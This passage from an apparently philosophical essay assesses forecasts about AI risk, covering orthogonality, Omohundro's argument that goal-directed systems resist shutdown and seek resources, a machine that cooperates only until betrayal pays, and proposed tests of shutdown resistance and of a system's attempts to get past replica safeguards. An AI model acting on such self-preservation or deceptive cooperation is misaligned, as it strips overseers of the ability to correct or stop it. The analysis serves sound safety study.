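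Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis uses goals of this demanding kind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) observes that he answers objections by supposing that engineers *could* give a machine stable and overwhelming final goals. That is enough for a claim about what is possible, but a forecast requires evidence that engineers will actually do so. A real system might instead have several conflicting goals. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* even considers it a realistic possibility that such conflicts would leave a superintelligent machine unable to act.

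### Being able to achieve goals and having them

A navigation program can plan a route to any address in the country without wanting to go anywhere. In Legg and Hutter's formula, too, the goal comes from the environment, so a high score shows that an agent can achieve goals set for it, but not that it has lasting goals of its own, which it would keep from one task to the next and pursue without being asked.

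This distinction matters for the best-known argument that machines will resist being switched off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Programmers don't have to put these aims in, because they follow from the assumption that the system acts rationally towards some goal. A system that has been shut down, for example, makes no further progress towards its goal. The argument doesn't apply without that assumption, as with a navigation program that has no destination.

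This should reassure us only so far, because an agent given a goal for an afternoon still has that goal all afternoon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a short errand gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent told to run a company for a year would have that reason all year. As people set long, open-ended tasks more often, it matters less for safety that the goals came from them.

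Not every agent with a goal has reason to seek more of everything. Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile when technology is poor or competitors already hold them. Even intelligence may not be worth having. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Researchers could look for lasting goals by giving a system 100 unrelated tasks. If it acquires extra computing power in the 90 tasks where this helps and in none of the ten where it doesn't, the computing power is probably just a means of completing the tasks. If it acquires more in all 100, even where this makes the result worse, a goal of its own would explain its behaviour better. Researchers could also tell the system to abandon a task halfway through and see whether it does.

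### Three forecasts without the word "intelligent"

Someone might forecast that a future system "will be wise enough not to harm us". *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue an accepted goal, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal deserves to be pursued. The forecast can be restated without either word: the system will know which of its actions would harm people, and it will avoid them even when they would help it finish its task.

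The first half is fairly easy to test by having the system predict the consequences of many actions and checking its answers. A good result is no evidence for the second half, since a poisoner also has to predict which dose is fatal. Testing the second half requires situations in which a harmful shortcut works better than the harmless method, including some unlike anything in the system's training and some in which nobody seems to be watching. *Architectural Wisdom* notes that intelligence has benchmarks, whereas the evidence about wisdom comes, at best, from individual cases.

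Why a machine behaves well also matters. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead to kindness: the machine might find that kindness helps it achieve its goals, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They doubt that any of these would be likely to occur, or would be enough, unless people deliberately designed for it. If a machine is kind because kindness helps it achieve its goals, we can learn little from its record about what it will do once it no longer needs us. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates with people until it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

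The second forecast, "it is not conscious, so it is no threat", becomes "the system has no experiences, so it will not do anything that seriously harms people". This follows only if some ability needed to cause serious harm depends on having experiences. Greenfield's view that consciousness is crucial for understanding might supply that premise. But researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, while they can test directly whether a system can plan an attack, deceive a guard or break into a computer. If it can, either it is conscious or these abilities don't require consciousness, and the danger is the same in both cases.

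Some people who offer this forecast may mean that an unconscious machine wouldn't *want* anything. If so, the relevant evidence is whether it has lasting goals. Even without them, it could do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, carelessly or on purpose. Whether the system is conscious matters a great deal to how we ought to treat it, but that is a separate question from whether it could do harm.

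The third forecast, "it is superintelligent, so it cannot be stopped", combines three claims. The first is that the system does better than any person at certain tasks, the second is that it will try to prevent people from stopping it, and the third is that it will succeed against everything they can use against it. Test results can support the first claim if the forecaster names the tasks, but that claim can be true without the other two. For example, AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but anyone can still unplug it.

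The second claim is about goals, and philosophers dispute it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge the hope that alignment will save us, partly by arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they haven't substantiated their claim that extremely powerful systems will engage in destructive conflict with humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more cautiously that if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before releasing an agent that it won't seek power. What a system does when somebody tries to interrupt it would be better evidence than any of these arguments.

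The third claim depends on the system's circumstances as much as on the system itself, including who controls the power supply, whether copies of it are running elsewhere, and what other AI systems the defenders have. A security team could run an exercise in which the system tries to get past a replica of the real safeguards while people try to shut it down. Getting past them would be a clear warning, but if the system failed, the team would still have to find out whether it had really tried. They would also need to repeat the exercise for the next model.
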